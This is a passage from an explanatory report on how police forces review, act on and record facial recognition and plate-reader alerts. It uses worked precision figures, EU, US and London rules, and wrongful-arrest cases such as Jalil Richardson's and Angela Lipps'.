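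Overall accuracy was about the same whether participants answered before seeing the software's verdict or saw it from the start. When a wrong verdict contradicted a correct answer, those who answered first kept their own answer 84 per cent of the time. But in about a quarter of the cases where the software was wrong, they had already made the same mistake, and they received no prompt to look again. Including these cases, they ended up agreeing with the software's errors in 2.8 per cent of all decisions, compared with 2.1 per cent for those who saw the verdict from the start.

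The software was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs, so the comparison depends on very few faces. Still, it is evidence that hiding the software's verdict from reviewers does not fully solve the problem. Hiding the verdict stops reviewers from copying it, but they can still make the same mistake on their own because some pairs are difficult for both people and software.

### What makes a second check independent

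In the railway station example, the second reviewer saw only the two pictures. Making a check independent in practice requires several things:

- The screen hides everything except the two original pictures, including the person's criminal record and the reason for the watchlist entry.
- The reviewer also receives pairs that the first reviewer rejected, and some that the force knows to be false. If only accepted pairs arrived, the reviewer would know the first answer without seeing it.
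- The reviewer has trained in comparing features and has passed a test on lookalikes chosen by the same software.
- The reviewer can answer "different" or "cannot tell", and either answer stops officers from acting on the match. A junior reviewer needs this protection when a senior colleague is keen to make an arrest.
- The reviewer records the features that led to the answer before learning what the first reviewer decided.

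The test in the third point matters because training and experience do not guarantee accuracy. Stewart and Kukucka report average error rates of around 30 per cent among professional examiners in simulated searches, with large differences between individuals. A force can use the test results to choose its reviewers.

Telling reviewers to ignore a score is not enough. Italy's police search system presents 50 candidates with similarity percentages. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) reports that officers are sometimes told to disregard the percentages. But in a 2018 experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, summarised by Kokje and colleagues, people took the software's answer into account even when told to ignore it.

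A second check need not take long. Hua and colleagues note that people in face-matching experiments typically answer in five or six seconds when there is no time pressure, though a proper feature-by-feature comparison takes longer. At a live deployment, a reviewer in a control room could examine the two images at the same time as the operator in the van.

### What a second reviewer adds

In the invented example, officers receive 18 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so precision is 64 per cent. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the false alerts and 5 per cent of the correct ones. On average, this leaves 2 false alerts and 17.1 correct ones:

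precision after one review = 17.1 ÷ (17.1 + 2) ≈ 90 per cent

If a second reviewer has the same error rates as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, the second review removes 80 per cent of the remaining false alerts and 5 per cent of the remaining correct ones, raising precision from 90 to about 98 per cent. If the second reviewer copies the first, precision stays at 90 per cent, just as the Reno sergeant's approval added no evidence to the casino's match.

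| Review | Correct alerts left | False alerts left | Correct alerts lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | 0 | 64% |
| One reviewer | 17.1 | 2 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Two reviewers, the second copying the first | 17.1 | 2 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Two reviewers with unrelated mistakes | 16.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 98% |
| Two reviewers, the second catching half of the false alerts that the first missed | 16.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 94% |
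| One reviewer with the error rates from the 2026 experiment | 12.1 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 85% |
| Two reviewers with those error rates and unrelated mistakes | 8.1 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 95% |

The 98 per cent figure is probably too high for a real system. Even if neither reviewer knows the other's answer, both look at the same pictures, so a lookalike who fools one is more likely than average to fool the other. If the second reviewer catches only half of the false alerts that the first one missed, precision falls to 94 per cent.

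The assumed loss of 5 per cent of correct alerts is also optimistic. In the last two rows, reviewers perform like the volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study at the highest security setting, accepting 21 per cent of lookalikes and 67 per cent of true matches. Two such reviewers would reject about ten of the 18 correct alerts. The loss in practice should be smaller because those volunteers judged unusually difficult true matches, but a force can only measure it by testing its own reviewers.

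A force can set the number of reviewers according to the consequences of an error. Requiring two reviewers is easier to justify before an arrest than before an officer approaches a possible missing teenager, because overlooking the teenager could be worse than a short conversation with the wrong person.

### The two-person rule in the EU and peer review in New Orleans

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second reviewer for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, whether in real time or afterwards. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

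The Act's preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two people who check a match, and it accepts automatic logs as a record of their separate checks. The word "separately" suggests that each person should reach their own conclusion, but the article does not expressly require the first person's answer to be hidden from the second. The second person could therefore see that answer and simply agree with it, which would add little to the first check.

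The requirement for two reviewers does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force therefore could not exempt itself. If EU law did not already provide the exemption, the member state would have to provide for it in national law.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and those for biometric identification now apply from 2 December 2027.

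New Orleans' draft policy makes peer review optional. All possible matches "should undergo peer review", whereas the investigator "must" personally compare each candidate's features with the submitted image. An investigator who skipped peer review could argue that it was only advised and that he had broken no rule. The supervisor's final approval does not depend on peer review either.

The draft requires training that covers image comparison, but investigators do not have to pass a test. As in New York, the colleagues who review the match know that the first investigator considers the person a "possible match candidate". To make the review independent, the department would have to replace "should" with "must", remove that label and collect each reviewer's answer before they discuss the case.

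### Confirming a number plate alert

Number plates need a different kind of check. Two people can usually agree on what a clear picture of a plate shows, so a second opinion on the same picture adds little. But the same characters can belong to another vehicle, and the entry may be out of date. Before stopping a car, an officer should therefore take four steps:

1. Read the plate in the picture or on the vehicle before looking at the text of the alert. Someone who already expects a "B" may not notice that the character is an "8".
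2. Check which state issued the plate. American states issue plates separately, so two vehicles can have the same number.
3. Compare the type, make and colour of the vehicle with the entry. If they differ, the reader may have matched the wrong vehicle, or a thief may have moved the plate to another one, and the officer needs to find out which.
4. Ask a dispatcher to search the current database and confirm that the entry is still active. The camera system may be using a copy of the hot list that is several hours old.

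How the officer asks the dispatcher also matters. If he reads out the plate number and state and asks which vehicle they belong to, the dispatcher has to look up the answer. If he asks whether the blue car in front of him is stolen, the dispatcher may see the word "stolen" on the screen and say yes without noticing that the record describes something else.

On 2 August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam and four girls from her family, aged 6 to 17, after a plate reader indicated that her vehicle was stolen. Officers drew their guns, made the girls lie face down in a car park, and handcuffed Gilliam and two of the girls. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle with the same plate number from Montana, while Gilliam was driving an SUV with Colorado plates. Police said an earlier theft report on her own car, which she had since got back, might have added to the confusion.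 In 2024, the city agreed to pay $1.9 million to settle the family's lawsuit.

Officers needed to compare the state and the type of vehicle with those in the entry, and they could have done both before anyone got out of the car. Rereading the plate characters would not have prevented the stop, because they did match. Confirming that the entry was active would probably not have been enough either, since the motorcycle was apparently still listed as stolen.

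## From a confirmed match to a stop or an arrest

A confirmed match is a reviewer's opinion that two pictures show the same person. That can be enough for an officer to look for someone in a crowd or start a conversation, but it rarely justifies an arrest unless a court has already issued a warrant. In Florida and North Dakota, police treated a resemblance as much stronger evidence than it was, and two people who lived in other states spent months in jail.

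### What a match can justify

Suppose both reviewers in the railway station example agree that the man on camera is Adam Reeve, whom detectives suspect of robbery. What the officers need depends on whether they want to stop him or arrest him.

| Action | What the match contributes | What else the officers need |
|---|---|---|
| Look for him | A face and a location | Nothing, if the force may lawfully run the camera and keep the entry |
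| Speak to him | A reason to approach this man and not another | Nothing, as long as he is free to walk away |
| Stop him | Evidence that he is the man on the watchlist | Facts that make the listed man a suspect, and a force policy that permits a stop |
| Arrest him | The same evidence of identity | A warrant and a check of his identity, or enough evidence of the robbery that does not come from the match |

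An officer may generally ask anyone in the street a question, and that person may decline to answer and leave. If one officer blocks a person's way while another asks for a name, the officers have made a stop and need grounds for it, whatever they call it.

Those grounds come from the watchlist entry, and the match only connects them to a particular man. If detectives listed Reeve on a hunch, the officers who find him still have only a hunch, however good the match. After a retrospective search, there may be no earlier grounds.

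The acceptable risk of error also depends on the action. In the hypothetical example of 28 alerts, one careful review raised precision to 90 per cent, so one in ten people officers approached would be the wrong person. Most people would accept that error rate for a polite question, but few would accept it for an arrest.

### What to tell the officer on the street

Officers often decide how to approach someone from a few words on a phone or over the radio. The message should make clear that the match is only possible, why the person is on the list, what officers may do and what nobody has verified. For Reeve, it might read:

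> This is a possible match. Two reviewers agree, but only from pictures. The man on the watchlist is a suspect in a shop robbery two weeks ago. No weapon was reported, and there is no warrant. Nobody has checked this man's identity in person. Speak to him and ask for identification. Do not arrest him on the match.

The force should send both pictures too, so that officers can compare the man in front of them with the watchlist photograph.

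The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which runs a face database that 221 agencies can search, says results are never "matches" and require independent investigation, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. Careful wording helps, but a detective can ignore it. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. They sent security footage to neighbouring agencies, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office identified Robert Dillon as a "possible match", his lawyer says in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026).

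Dillon told police that he had been more than 300 miles away. Police used the match as their key evidence against his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. They should have checked the alibi to test the match, because a resemblance to a man in grainy footage could not show where Dillon had been. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

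### When a reviewer withdraws an alert

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew their guns on students at Kenwood High School because of an alert that safety staff had cancelled 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The alert came from Omnilert, a commercial system connected to the school's cameras, which looks for objects that resemble firearms and, unlike a watchlist system, does not identify anyone. But the cancellation of a watchlist alert could fail to reach officers in the same way.

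The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review. |
| 7.05 to 7.06 pm | Two school safety managers and a school safety facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours. |
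| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Officers detained four teenagers, one of whom had been holding a bag of Doritos.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. The Baltimore Banner reported that fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that enlarging the picture on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

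The official timeline contradicts CBS News Baltimore's *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, which places the cancellation after the search. The students have sued, alleging that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. That allegation is harder to rule out, because the finding that the principal missed the message relies largely on the principal's own account.

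The alert also became more alarming as people passed it on. The software had flagged an object that might be a gun, and three reviewers had dismissed it, but the officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. The lawsuit alleges that they had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. Someone in the police department had helped to cancel the alert, but the cancellation apparently did not reach the officers.

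A force can make this less likely in several ways:

- Send unreviewed alerts only to the people who review them. Fewer than 1 per cent of the school system's alerts required a call to the police, so everyone else was receiving messages that they almost never needed. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts.
- Show the cancellation on top of the picture, in the same app, so that nobody can open the alert without seeing it.
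- Give each alert a number, and have the dispatcher check its current status before sending anyone.
- If officers are already on their way, radio the cancellation and wait for each unit to acknowledge it.
- Let only the reviewers reinstate a cancelled alert. Anyone who disagrees should call them, as Baltimore County now tells its school administrators to do.

The same steps apply when detectives remove a suspect from a watchlist while officers are already looking for him.

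Baltimore County responded mainly with more training, which does little to fix a message that is easy to miss. There was still a case for repeating the original training. The school system supplied no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not confirm that staff had attended it.

### Why a photo line-up can repeat the software's mistake

After the software proposes a candidate, a detective may show a witness the candidate's photograph in a line-up with several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the candidate, this looks like corroboration.

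A line-up works best when police found the suspect for reasons unrelated to his appearance, such as a tip about a phone number. If the tip was wrong, the innocent suspect is no more likely than the fillers to look like the offender. A facial recognition search removes this protection because the software picks the faces most like the offender's from a large collection, perhaps of millions. An innocent candidate therefore probably resembles the offender, and the witness may pick the candidate because of that resemblance.

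Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes the ACLU's argument in Dillon's lawsuit that a false match will, "by algorithmic design, resemble the actual perpetrator". Police make the problem worse when they choose line-up fillers who resemble the candidate rather than the offender, because the candidate is then likely to look more like the offender than anyone else in the line-up.

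A witness's choice changes the odds in the same way as a supervisor's approval. The choice multiplies the odds by the chance that the witness would pick the suspect if guilty, divided by the chance that the witness would pick the suspect if innocent.

Suppose the odds of guilt are even before a witness makes a choice, and the witness would pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to the offender 8 per cent of the time, picking the suspect raises the odds of guilt to 7.5 to 1 (60/8). If an innocent suspect would be a lookalike whom the witness would pick 40 per cent of the time, the odds rise to only 1.5 to 1 (60/40).

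| How police found the suspect | Chance of guilt before the line-up | After one witness picks him | After two witnesses pick him |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tip unrelated to his appearance | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| A facial recognition search | 50% | 60% | 69% |

These percentages are invented, and the ACLU's argument comes from a lawsuit, not an experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The last column also assumes that the witnesses' mistakes are unrelated, so, as with two reviewers, 69 per cent is probably too high.

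### Jalil Richardson

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car in a supermarket car park and found it was stolen when he tried to register it. The seller had given him a fake Georgia identity document, according to WSOC-TV. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a facial recognition search, which returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, as a possible match with a similarity score of 85 per cent. The buyer and his brother, who had also been at the sale, both picked Richardson out of a photo line-up. Officers then obtained a warrant.

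Reason reports that Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville. His own figure of "over 50 days" refers only to the Florida jail. Timesheets showed that he was at work about 400 miles away when the car was sold. His lawyer tried for months to present this evidence before prosecutors dropped the case in 2026. By then Richardson had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

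The sheriff's office objects to calling this an AI misidentification. In a statement to Action News Jax, it said that the software had only suggested a possible suspect and that the two witnesses identified Richardson at separate times. Each had spent about 30 minutes with the seller, and a judge later found probable cause.

This defence has some force. Half an hour with someone usually leaves a better memory than a glimpse of a robber running away, and two identifications are normally better than one. But both witnesses were looking at a face the software had selected because it resembled the seller's. Prosecutors said the 85 per cent match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause, but all three rested on the same fact, Richardson's resemblance to the seller.

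The line-up may have had another fault. Richardson told WSOC-TV that the description mentioned dreadlocks and a big nose and that the other men in the line-up looked nothing like him. If so, a witness who remembered little more than the seller's hair could have picked Richardson.

The sheriff's office also described the similarity score as a "probability rating" of how similar the patterns in two photographs are, although such scores are not probabilities. The office had not told the station what score it considers high enough to pursue a lead.

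Sheriff T.K. Waters has set a stricter standard himself. Discussing Dillon's case, he said that if a detective offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office", and that he expected "a lot more" evidence. In Richardson's case, Reason could identify only one other investigative technique, the line-ups, though the office also mentioned unspecified "other information" in its statement.

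### Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Like Randal Reid, she says she had never been to the state where the crime took place.

Surveillance video showed a woman using a fake military identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars. The neighbouring West Fargo Police Department uses Clearview AI, which identified what the department's chief called a "potential suspect with similar features" to Lipps, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*. West Fargo sent this to Fargo police as "intelligence information". A Fargo detective compared the video with Lipps' driving licence photo and social media accounts, and Lipps became a suspect.

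Police arrested her in July 2025. She spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, where she faced eight charges. The case ended on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

The detective examined the same resemblance a second time. This comparison was not independent, because the detective knew that another department had proposed Lipps. More photographs of Lipps could have helped rule her out if they had shown a scar or another feature that the woman in the video lacked, but they could not show that Lipps had been in Fargo.

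Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his department did not use facial recognition and "would not have allowed" West Fargo's system, but his detective acted on its result anyway. Each agency could assume that somebody else had checked the match. West Fargo had supplied only a lead, and the officers who held Lipps in Tennessee were dealing with a fugitive wanted by another state.

A department that receives such a lead should ask for the original picture, the name of the database, the other candidates and a statement of what remains unverified. It should record that the lead came from facial recognition, so that the prosecutor and the judge know this before anyone signs a warrant. If the sender cannot supply these details, the detective should treat the name as an anonymous tip.

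An agency that sends a facial recognition result to another agency may share responsibility for an arrest based on it. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Dillon, names Sheriff Waters as the official who sets policy on the quality of facial recognition results and on sharing them with partner agencies. It also names as a defendant the sergeant it describes as responsible for sending results to Jacksonville Beach. These are allegations, and a court has yet to decide whether an agency is liable for an arrest that another agency makes on its lead.

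### Evidence that can test a match

Before an arrest, a supervisor can check whether each piece of evidence would still count against the person if he looked nothing like the offender. A fingerprint on the fake identity document would still count, but a line-up, a detective's comparison of photographs or a colleague's remark that "it looks like him" would not.

| Person | What pointed to them | What contradicted it | What police could have checked before the arrest |
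|---|---|---|---|
| Jalil Richardson | A similarity score of 85 per cent and two line-up identifications | Timesheets from his job in North Carolina | His employer's records, his phone's location, and any calls or messages between him and the buyer |
| Angela Lipps | A lead from another department and a detective's comparison | Bank records of purchases in Tennessee | Her card payments, her phone's location and any record of travel to North Dakota |
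| Robert Dillon | A possible match from another agency | His statement that he was more than 300 miles away | His phone's location, card payments and work records |
| "Nick" | A match with photographs from a dating app | Another man had copied the photographs from his Facebook page | The phone number, email address and internet connection behind the account |

In the last case, the software matched the face correctly. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested a 38-year-old man whom Payne (2026) calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Someone on a dating app had sent two photographs of Nick to an undercover officer, believing that the officer was a 13-year-old girl. Any number of careful reviewers would have confirmed the match, because the photographs did show Nick. Only evidence about who controlled the account could have revealed the impersonation.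 After Nick posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them a baby, Biometric Update reports.

With the right legal authority, police can obtain records from a suspect's employer, bank or phone company without telling him. Detectives may worry that asking him for an alibi would give him time to run or destroy evidence, but they can check these records first. Richardson complained that nobody contacted him before the arrest, and police could have started with his records instead. This might have taken days or weeks, but the crimes, a car sale in Richardson's case and a bank fraud in Lipps', did not call for an immediate arrest.

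Records can also mislead, since a worker may have clocked in for an absent colleague, or a suspect may have left his phone at home. Records are still useful because they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the match.

After police make an arrest, somebody should have to check the alibi within a few days. Richardson's lawyer offered the timesheets for months, and the delay probably did more harm than the original mistake.

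### Detroit's rules on arrests and line-ups

Detroit's first facial recognition policy, from 2019, allowed searches only for suspected violent crimes and home invasions, and treated a match as a lead that could never be the sole basis for an arrest. Yet in 2023, after a false match, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours. Police can easily satisfy a rule against relying on a match alone if a line-up counts as additional evidence.

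In 2024 the city settled Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest, and the settlement closed this gap with two rules. Police may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They also may not put a candidate in a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence already links him to the crime.

The order matters because a witness who has studied a lookalike's photograph may later remember that face instead of the offender's. Requiring other evidence first also makes the case less dependent on the line-up, which is weak evidence. If a fingerprint and phone records have raised the odds of guilt to 20 to 1, the case is already strong, and a line-up that multiplies those odds by 1.5 raises them only to 30 to 1. Detectives could still argue over what counts as "reliable", so before a witness sees any photographs, a supervisor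 should record which evidence met the test.

Facial recognition searches by Detroit police then fell from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced an investigative lead.

The settlement probably contributed to the decline in use, but the decline began before 2024. Woodruff's lawsuit and the publicity around it may also have made detectives more cautious. Since 2022 the department has spent nothing on the technology, partly because it can use the Michigan State Police's system.

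The fall does not show that the remaining searches are more accurate. A search may fail to produce a lead because the offender is not in the database, because the picture is poor or because a reviewer correctly rejected every candidate. Nine searches are also too few to estimate the long-run rate well, since one lead in nine is consistent with anything from below 1 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. The published figures do not show whether that lead identified the right person.

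The absence of a known wrongful arrest in 2024 or 2025 also doesn't show whether the rules work. If searches had led to known wrongful arrests at the 2023 rate of one in a hundred, there would still have been about a 69 per cent chance of none in the 37 searches over those two years. Fewer searches do reduce the risk to innocent people, even if each search is as error-prone as before, because there are fewer opportunities for a false match.

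It is just as uncertain how many crimes go unsolved because Detroit searches less. The city ran 91 fewer searches in 2025 than in 2023. If those searches would have produced leads at the 2025 rate, it lost about ten leads a year. Some would have pointed to the wrong person, and detectives might have solved some of the other cases in other ways. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's Board of Police Commissioners, welcomed the fall and said facial recognition should be a "last resort". To measure the effect on unsolved crimes, Detroit would need to follow the cases in which detectives had a usable picture but did not search, and compare how often they solved them with how often they solved similar cases before the settlement.

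## What to record and what to report

A police force can work out how often its alerts are wrong only if officers record every alert, including those a reviewer rejects and those that end with officers letting someone go. Forces more often count searches and arrests, but those totals don't show how many people officers stopped by mistake.

### Who reads the record

| Reader | What they need | When they need it |
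|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Both pictures, the reason for the watchlist entry, each reviewer's answer and what officers did | Before officers act, and again by the end of the shift |
| Defendant | The full record of their own case, including other candidates, failed searches and edits to the picture | At the first court hearing, with a summary in any warrant application |
| Elected body | Totals for every outcome, breaches of the rules, emergency uses and costs | Every quarter, and before voting on money or new powers |
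| Public | The same totals without names, and definitions of the terms | When the elected body gets them, or after a short delay |

A supervisor needs the details of an alert in time to stop a bad arrest. A council cannot supervise individual alerts, but it can notice patterns, such as one unit making most of the mistakes or officers claiming an emergency every week.

Elected bodies also need to know what deployments cost. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, writes that the Metropolitan Police cannot prove that cameras improve public safety more than other methods would unless it publishes these costs. Garbett wants the force to stop using live facial recognition, but someone who wanted to expand it would need the same figures.

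### The New Orleans log

The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy would have officers log every request for facial recognition and every use of it. Each entry would contain:

- the requesting officer's name and employee number
- the name of the supervisor who approved the request
- the date of approval
- the crime that justifies the search
- the suspect's age, gender and race
- the department's item number for the case
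- whether the search produced a match
- whether it led to an arrest or charges.

A council member could learn from the log, for example, whether one lieutenant approved nearly every request or whether detectives searched for people suspected of minor offences. But the log would leave several important questions unanswered.

| Question | Closest field in the log | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
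| How many proposed matches did reviewers reject? | Match, yes or no | "No" could mean that the software found nobody or that a reviewer rejected everyone it found. |
| Whom did officers stop and release? | Arrest or charges, yes or no | A stop without an arrest looks the same as no stop. |
| Which matches later proved wrong? | Arrest or charges, yes or no | A mistaken arrest looks the same as a correct one. |
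| Who compared the faces? | Approving supervisor | The supervisor may not have looked at the pictures. |
| Where did the match come from? | None | Nobody can compare the error rates of different systems. |
| Which requests did supervisors refuse? | Date of approval | A refused request has no such date, so officers may not log it at all. |

Some of the missing information would exist elsewhere. The draft requires a report to the detective when a search finds nobody, and a record of where information came from if the department knows. An auditor would have to open every case file to find these records. Some might be gone, because the department would purge request files every year, except those still needed for open cases.

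Under the New Orleans rules, detectives would have 30 days to log the match and any arrest. They would have to update the log if they made an arrest later, but no clause requires an update when a case fails. A case like Jalil Richardson's, which prosecutors dropped, would therefore remain in the statistics as a match that led to an arrest.

The field for race has a similar problem. A wrong match involves two people, the offender in the picture and the man officers stopped, but the log has room for only one. An auditor needs the details of the person officers stopped to find out whether mistakes fall more heavily on one group.

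### Randal Reid and disclosure to the defence

Police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid in November 2022 on warrants from Louisiana, where thieves had bought designer handbags with stolen credit cards. A detective in Jefferson Parish had reportedly identified him with Clearview AI. The detective's sworn warrant application did not mention facial recognition, according to the New York Times, and attributed the identification to a "credible source".

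A judge who reads those words probably imagines a person, perhaps an informant who knows Reid. The judge has no reason to ask how clear the camera picture was, how many other faces the software proposed or whether Reid had ever been to Louisiana. Police in Baton Rouge reportedly relied on the same identification to get another warrant. Reid's lawyer said the Jefferson Parish sheriff withdrew his warrant because of differences between Reid's face and the one on camera, including Reid's mole. If the judge had known that the identification came from software, he could have asked before signing whether anyone had looked for such differences.

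American prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*. But they can hand over facial recognition records only if the police kept them and passed them on. Under the NYPD policy, a report on each approved match goes into the case file. The department also gives facial recognition information about a criminal case to the prosecutor, who shares it with the defence as pre-trial disclosure law requires.

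Searches that find nobody are easier to overlook. The NYPD's specialist unit found no match in Trevis Williams' case, which was evidence in his favour if the unit's search included his photograph. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter asking the inspector general to investigate, alleges that the case notes credited the later match to the wrong unit. If so, a defence lawyer who relied on those notes would have asked the wrong unit how it identified Williams.

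The defence needs the original picture, any edited version, the names of the database and software, the list of candidates with their scores, and the conclusion of each person who compared the faces. It also needs a record of every earlier search for the same face.

Reid spent six days in jail, so disclosure shortly before a trial would have come too late for him. The warrant application should state that the name came from facial recognition and then set out the evidence that does not derive from the match. The New Orleans draft would keep approvals and match reports in the case file, but it does not require officers to tell the judge that facial recognition was used.

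### New York's disclosure laws

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, passed in 2020, requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. It also requires the inspector general for the NYPD to check every year whether officers follow these policies.

In the first attempt at such a check, the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD’s Response to the POST Act* (2022) found that the police had largely met the act's requirements for their policies, but had repeated so much general wording across the 36 documents that the inspector general could not assess whether officers complied. For example, many policies did not make clear which agencies could see the data or how long the police would keep it. An auditor can test a rule to delete a picture after 30 days, but not a rule to keep it for as long as the law allows.

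The report made 15 recommendations, including written limits on editing pictures and periodic audits of the unit that runs facial recognition searches. In February 2025 the investigators told the City Council that three new bills followed 11 of their recommendations and that the NYPD still rejected nine of those 11, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Comments on proposed legislation related to surveillance technology oversight* (2025). The council passed all three bills in April.

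The New York City Council's *Local Law 55 of 2025* (2025), which deals with facial recognition, requires police to describe and date every edit to a picture and keep a copy of each edited version. It does not expressly require them to keep the original. A force that copies this rule should add that requirement, because nobody can see what the editing changed without the original.

The same law requires a published annual audit showing how often detectives use the technology and for what. The audit must give the number of requests from investigators and the number of searches, divided into possible matches, rejected images and searches without a match. It must also count searches in misdemeanour and felony cases, with separate figures for crimes such as murder and robbery. But the audit need not report how many possible matches proved wrong or how many people police stopped or arrested, so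 it could count the match that led to Williams' arrest as an ordinary possible match. The law took effect in September 2025 without a deadline for the first audit, and none appears to have been published yet.

The New York City Council's *Local Law 56 of 2025* (2025) requires police to log the recipient and date whenever they give surveillance data to an outside organisation. Most disclosures to other government bodies are exempt, but police must still log those to the two federal agencies responsible for immigration enforcement and the border, unless the data go to a joint task force for a criminal investigation.

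### The Metropolitan Police's deployment records

London's records are much more detailed. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has a row for every deployment of live facial recognition, with the place, the watchlist's length, the threshold, the estimated number of faces and the number of alerts. The force classifies the alerts as true or false and counts those that led to an arrest, another outcome or no action.

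Deployment records include the total number of alerts, so outsiders can calculate precision. The South West Londoner, a local news site, used these records to find that false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025.

The rows for January 2026 add up to 21 deployments and 200 alerts. 112 alerts led to an arrest, 23 to another outcome and 65 to no action. Only two alerts were false, so at least 63 that the force considered correct led to no action. There may be good reasons for this, for instance that someone on the list because of a court order was obeying it. But a reader who saw only the 112 arrests would not know that nearly a third of the alerts led to no action.

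Officers may also have stopped and questioned a person whose alert is recorded as "no action". Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a Monday deployment in Victoria at which officers approached a man after an alert, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police said that this deployment and another in Tottenham led to six arrests. The force's rows for Monday 11 May fit that description, with one arrest in Victoria and five in Tottenham. They list Victoria's other two alerts as "no action". If Reuters was describing the same day, the man's alert was one of those two.

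London's record has no column for stops, so a reader cannot tell whether officers detained a wrongly flagged person or left them alone. According to the South West Londoner, officers held Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, for 30 minutes after a false alert, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. A record like London's would list his case as one false alert without an arrest.

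The number of alerts the force classified as true or false doesn't always match the number it counted. In Streatham on 13 July it counted six alerts but classified only four, and at Marble Arch on 4 August it counted seven but classified six. In Lewisham on 7 May it counted five but classified six. At King's Cross on 16 May all three alerts led to arrests, but the force classified none of them. These are probably clerical slips, but false alerts are so rare that a few missing classifications matter. The record to early September contains 13 false alerts. If the three unclassified alerts in Streatham and at Marble Arch were also false, there would be 16, almost a quarter more.

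A row for North Finchley is dated 2 March but sits among the early June deployments. Sorting the record by date would put its three alerts in the wrong quarter.

The force lists all 13 false alerts as "confirmed". Under the College of Policing's definition, this would mean that officers spoke to every person flagged and that no operator rejected an alert from the pictures alone. That seems unlikely, since in the previous year's results officers did not stop four of the ten people the system wrongly flagged. The force may use "confirmed" more loosely, or it may leave out alerts that operators reject at once. If it leaves them out, the software is less precise than the record suggests, which is why a published report needs to define its terms.

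### Reporting duties in the EU and Washington State

Under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, police must notify the national authority that supervises AI products and the one that protects personal data each time they use live facial recognition in public. Both authorities report to the European Commission every year, and the Commission publishes combined figures. The reports must include the number of authorisation requests decided by judges or independent authorities and the outcomes, so refusals will be visible. The article does not expressly require figures on false matches or on people stopped by mistake.

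From December 2027, the act will also require police to document each retrospective search in the case file and report on these searches every year. The system will have to automatically log when it ran, which database it searched, which pictures produced a match and who verified the result. Neither the New Orleans log nor the London record includes the names of the people who verified a match.

Washington State's facial recognition law, as the legislature passed it in 2020, requires judges to report the warrants for facial recognition surveillance that they refuse as well as those they grant. These reports go to the state's court administrator the following January. Police who applied for such warrants must give a legislative body a summary of the age, race and similar characteristics of the people named in them, without identifying anyone. The law also requires police to tell defendants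 before trial that they used facial recognition. This is more than the New Orleans draft offers, but a defendant could still spend weeks in jail before being told.

### One record for every alert

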